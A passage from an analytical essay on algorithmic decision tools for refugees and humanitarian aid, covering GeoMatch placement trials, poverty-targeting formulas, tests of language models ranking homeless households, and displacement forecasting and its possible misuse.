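| US, original data | Model's own predictions | 33.7% | 13.2 | Not given |
| US, original data | Actual outcomes, weighted | 33.7% | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| US, updated data | Model's own predictions | 34.2% | 8.4 | Not given |
| US, updated data | Actual outcomes, weighted | 34.2% | 4.3 | −7.0 to 15.7 |
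| Switzerland, 2018 simulation | Model's own predictions | 15% | 11 | Not given |
| Switzerland, trial | Random assignment, adults in month 36 | 44.8% | 4.6 | 0.8 to 8.5 |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the original estimates were not exaggerated. Several variants of their calculation support those estimates and exclude a gain of zero. But in the updated American data, the gain estimated from actual outcomes was about half what the model predicted, and the interval around it includes both no gain and a gain nearly twice the model's prediction.

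The trial is better evidence, and its gain was a little under half of what the Swiss simulation had predicted. The simulation had no nationality quotas and placed a whole year's arrivals at once, both of which make matching easier, so the winner's curse need not explain the difference. For the people placed in 2022 and 2023, the tool predicted a gain of 3.0 points under the real quotas, and the trial measured 3.9 points.

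### What the software replaced

The trial cannot show that GeoMatch makes better placements than a careful official, because it compared GeoMatch with something close to a lottery. Swiss officials normally distribute these refugees according to each canton's population and the balance of nationalities, without meeting them. American placements seem to have been little better than random at finding people work. Bansak and Paulson estimate that one agency's placements achieved 69% of the best possible employment, compared with 67% for random placement.

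People who think the state owes refugees a human decision-maker therefore have less reason to object to GeoMatch than to an AI that decides asylum claims, since nobody was listening to the refugees before GeoMatch was introduced. They could still argue that an official should meet refugees like the Karimis and ask what work they have done, which might lead to better placements than either the software or the lottery. The trial did not test this, and the interviews would cost far more than the 50 Swiss francs per adult that Bansak and colleagues assume for running GeoMatch.

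Swiss officers accepted 96.5% of GeoMatch's recommendations and 97.3% of the random ones, so their agreement is not evidence that a recommendation was good. Officers had no better information about where a stranger would find work, so their high acceptance rate may not be automation bias, even though it looks like it. They could catch exceptions that were missing from the software's data, and their notes show that many overrides concerned family ties or medical needs. Human review is easier to defend when officers check for a few specific facts like these than when they have to redo the software's prediction.

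### Whose goal the software pursues

The Swiss government chose employment during the first three years as the goal. Many refugees want to work, and employment is easy to measure. But GeoMatch would count a month of washing dishes the same as a month of nursing. If a nurse could start kitchen work at once in one canton, or spend two years requalifying in another and then work in a hospital, GeoMatch would recommend the first canton.

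The trial's cost-benefit calculation also counts only the state's gains. It values each extra month of employment at 1,950 francs, of which about 1,500 is support that the federal government no longer has to pay and the rest is tax and social security contributions. On this basis the tool returns about 27 francs for each franc spent, excluding development costs. The calculation omits the wages that refugees keep, so it understates their benefit, but it also omits anything they lose by living in a place they would not have chosen.

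Refugees had almost no say in where they went. Swiss officials consider preferences only for narrow legal reasons, such as close family ties or health. The law also restricts moves between cantons, and anyone left their first canton within three years in only 5.4% of comparison cases. Bansak and Paulson cite a lack of data on refugees' preferences as an obstacle to matching schemes that would respect those preferences. Governments could collect this data by asking refugees where they want to live.

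In 2022 Avidit Acharya, Kirk Bansak and Jens Hainmueller proposed a compromise in which the government sets a minimum average chance of employment and the software assigns refugees to the places they prefer as far as that minimum allows. If the Karimis had a cousin in the market town, they might choose it, and nobody would have to give anything up. If they wanted the port, the government would have to justify overriding them for the Demirs' sake, a trade-off that GeoMatch now makes without anyone discussing it.

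Bansak and colleagues argue that a refugee who did not know her own circumstances would prefer GeoMatch, because results improved across the whole range of outcomes. Like the similar argument for accurate asylum decisions, this works only if no identifiable group loses. Women are an identifiable group, and GeoMatch uses sex to predict employment. If it predicted that women would gain little from the best cantons, it would tend to give those places to men. The trial included only about 350 women among 2,156 adults, too few to measure a small loss reliably. It also cannot show which individuals did worse than they would have without GeoMatch.

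No refugee agreed to take part in the trial. Stanford University's ethics board waived consent because the experiment was part of routine placement and used administrative records. Running the trial without consent is easier to defend than testing age-estimation software on children, because each refugee still went to a canton where the ordinary procedure could have sent them. But even with a low risk, the government could have told refugees about the trial and offered the usual procedure to anyone who objected. Those who objected might have differed from the rest in ways that made the results less general.

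### Formulas that decide who gets aid

Placement software distributes places that someone will fill in any case, but aid agencies often have to leave people with nothing. In Lebanon and Jordan, where most Syrian refugees live outside camps, agencies have used scoring systems to decide which families need help most.

A poverty formula starts with a detailed survey of what a sample of families spend. Statisticians then look in the aid agency's registration files for facts associated with low spending, such as having many children or a disabled parent. The formula uses these facts to predict what every registered family spends, and the agency pays those with the lowest predicted spending first until the money runs out.

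In *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (2021), Onur Altındağ and colleagues tested this approach in Lebanon. Their formula used only information that agencies already collected, and it compared well with the usual method, which requires a survey of every family. They then checked its predictions on a new random sample of families.

According to Undark, Jordan's Vulnerability Assessment Framework compares households by factors beyond spending, including income, debt, health, housing and caring duties. The framework is not an AI tool, but newer AI systems may adopt its categories of need. The choice of categories matters because a family that borrows to buy food may spend as much as a family with a wage, and a formula based on spending alone would rank them equally.

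A poverty formula makes an exclusion error when it leaves out a family that should qualify, and an inclusion error when it selects one that should not. These errors should be counted separately from the effects of a small budget. Suppose 400 of 1,000 families cannot afford enough food, and an agency has money for 400. If the formula selects 300 of the hungry families and 100 others, it wrongly excludes 100. If donors then halve the budget, even a perfect formula would leave out 200 hungry families, and a realistic one that selected 170 hungry families and 30 others would leave out 230. Most of those 230 go without because of the cut, and the agency would mislead them if it blamed their score.

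Such cuts have become common. The United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025, and several European governments have also reduced theirs. Kapila writes in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid* that the cuts first hit long-standing systems for monitoring food supplies and health, which produce much of the data that humanitarian AI depends on. An agency may therefore rely more on a formula just as its information gets worse. For example, a formula fitted to Lebanese families' spending before the currency collapsed in late 2019 could have ranked families badly a year later, much as the pandemic weakened GeoMatch's predictions.

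Appeals can correct some exclusion errors. A mother can report that her eldest son, whom the file lists as a possible earner, has left home. She will find it harder to challenge the weight the formula gives to having an adult son, especially if the agency keeps that weight secret to stop families from changing their answers. And if the agency has already promised all 200 payments, it can accept her appeal only by removing another family. It could reserve 20 payments for appeals, but 20 families on the original list would then have to wait.

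A better test would be to visit a random sample of the families the agency had excluded and count how many were going hungry, because the result would not depend on who appeals. If 15 in every 100 were, the agency could estimate the total and look for groups the formula often missed, such as widows or recent arrivals. It should then help the families in the sample who need it. This would cost money too, but a few hundred visits are much cheaper than interviewing every family.

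A family can also lose aid at a step that involves no judgement about need. Tech Policy Press' *The Democratic Deficit in AI Humanitarian Systems* describes a registration system in Uganda that had difficulty reading the fingerprints of elderly people and people whose hands were worn from manual work. As a result, some refugees did not receive food. A perfect poverty formula would not have helped them, but a staff member with the authority to accept another proof of identity could have done so at once.

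People are hardly freer to refuse an aid agency's terms than to refuse a face scan at the border. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* points out that people in a crisis often have to provide information before they can register or receive help, and may be unable to foresee how others will use that information. An agency could ask separately for permission to train software on a family's records, and still pay the family if it refused.

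### Language models ranking people in need

A poverty formula is crude, but it gives the same family the same score each time. A language model can read a whole interview and consider details that no formula includes, so an understaffed agency might be tempted to use one to rank its cases. The closest evidence on how well this works concerns homeless people in St. Louis, Missouri.

In *Street-Level AI* (2025), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues gave two language models the questionnaires of 1,584 homeless households, divided into single adults, families and young people. Each time, the models chose which of two households should have priority for longer-term housing. The researchers combined these choices into a ranking, then repeated the process to see whether the ranking changed.

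The rankings changed a great deal between runs of the same model. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement between two runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. At the lower end, a second run was almost like drawing lots again. If two rankings of the 561 young people were unrelated, only about six of the top 56 in one would also be in the top 56 in the other.

The models' rankings also had little in common with the official scores used in St. Louis. This is weaker evidence against the models, because their instructions asked them to choose a household for housing without giving the official scoring rules, so they had to infer the city's priorities. The official scores are also open to criticism, because they predicted moderately well which single adults received intensive help but were hardly better than chance for families and young people. Some of this may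 reflect which housing was available when a household applied.

Both models were small and are now old. The researchers chose models they could run on their own computers to avoid sending confidential records to a commercial service. An aid agency that holds refugees' addresses and medical histories would have good reason to do the same. Current small models may be much more consistent, and the agency could check by running one twice on the same files before relying on it.

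Larger models were tested only in a simpler experiment with ten pairs of households from published data. Given only predictions of which households would become homeless again, nearly all of them preferred to give the longer-term housing to the lower-risk household. GPT-3.5 preferred the higher-risk household. Both choices can be defended, since the first favours people who are likely to succeed and the second favours people in the greatest difficulty. An aid agency has to choose between these principles itself, because otherwise the choice will depend on which model it buys.

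### Forecasting where people will flee

Some humanitarian software forecasts the movement of populations and makes no decision about any individual. UNHCR started Project Jetson in 2017 to forecast movements between regions of Somalia, using data on violence, rainfall and market prices. The team included goat prices because refugees had told UNHCR staff that they sold their goats before leaving, since the animals would not survive the journey. The Danish Refugee Council's Foresight, developed with IBM, forecasts how many people from a country will be displaced over the next one to three years.

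Such a forecast can have a small average error without being useful. If a country had two million displaced people and the number normally grew by 60,000 a year, someone who predicted no change would be wrong by about 3% in a normal year. If a war displaced another 500,000 people in one year out of ten, that person's average error would still be below 5%, although they would have missed the only year when a warning mattered. A fair test would therefore compare the forecast's error with the error from repeating last year's figure, and separately measure how well the forecast predicted sudden increases. Regional forecasts like Jetson's are harder to make, because numbers in a small area can jump within weeks and there are few past emergencies to learn from.

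An aid agency can make good use of an uncertain forecast. If storing tents for 10,000 people costs one million dollars, and being unprepared would do harm that the agency values at ten million, it should store the tents whenever the chance of needing them exceeds 10%. That decision could be right even if the tents went unused nearly nine times in ten.

A border force can use the same forecast to post guards along the route. Kapila warns that AI that directs refugees towards safety could also show belligerents where those refugees are going. People turned back on the way might never reach an official who could hear their claim. They would have no refusal to appeal against, and might not know that a forecast had played any part.

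The risk depends on how detailed the forecast is and who receives it. A yearly total for a whole country helps an agency plan its budget but is little use to a militia deciding where to wait. A forecast for a particular road and week is far more useful to both. An agency could restrict such details to the local staff who prepare food and shelter. But UNHCR and the Danish Refugee Council rely heavily on government funding, and some of those governments also pay to stop refugees before they reach the border. The agencies may therefore find it hard to refuse a donor who asks to see the forecast.
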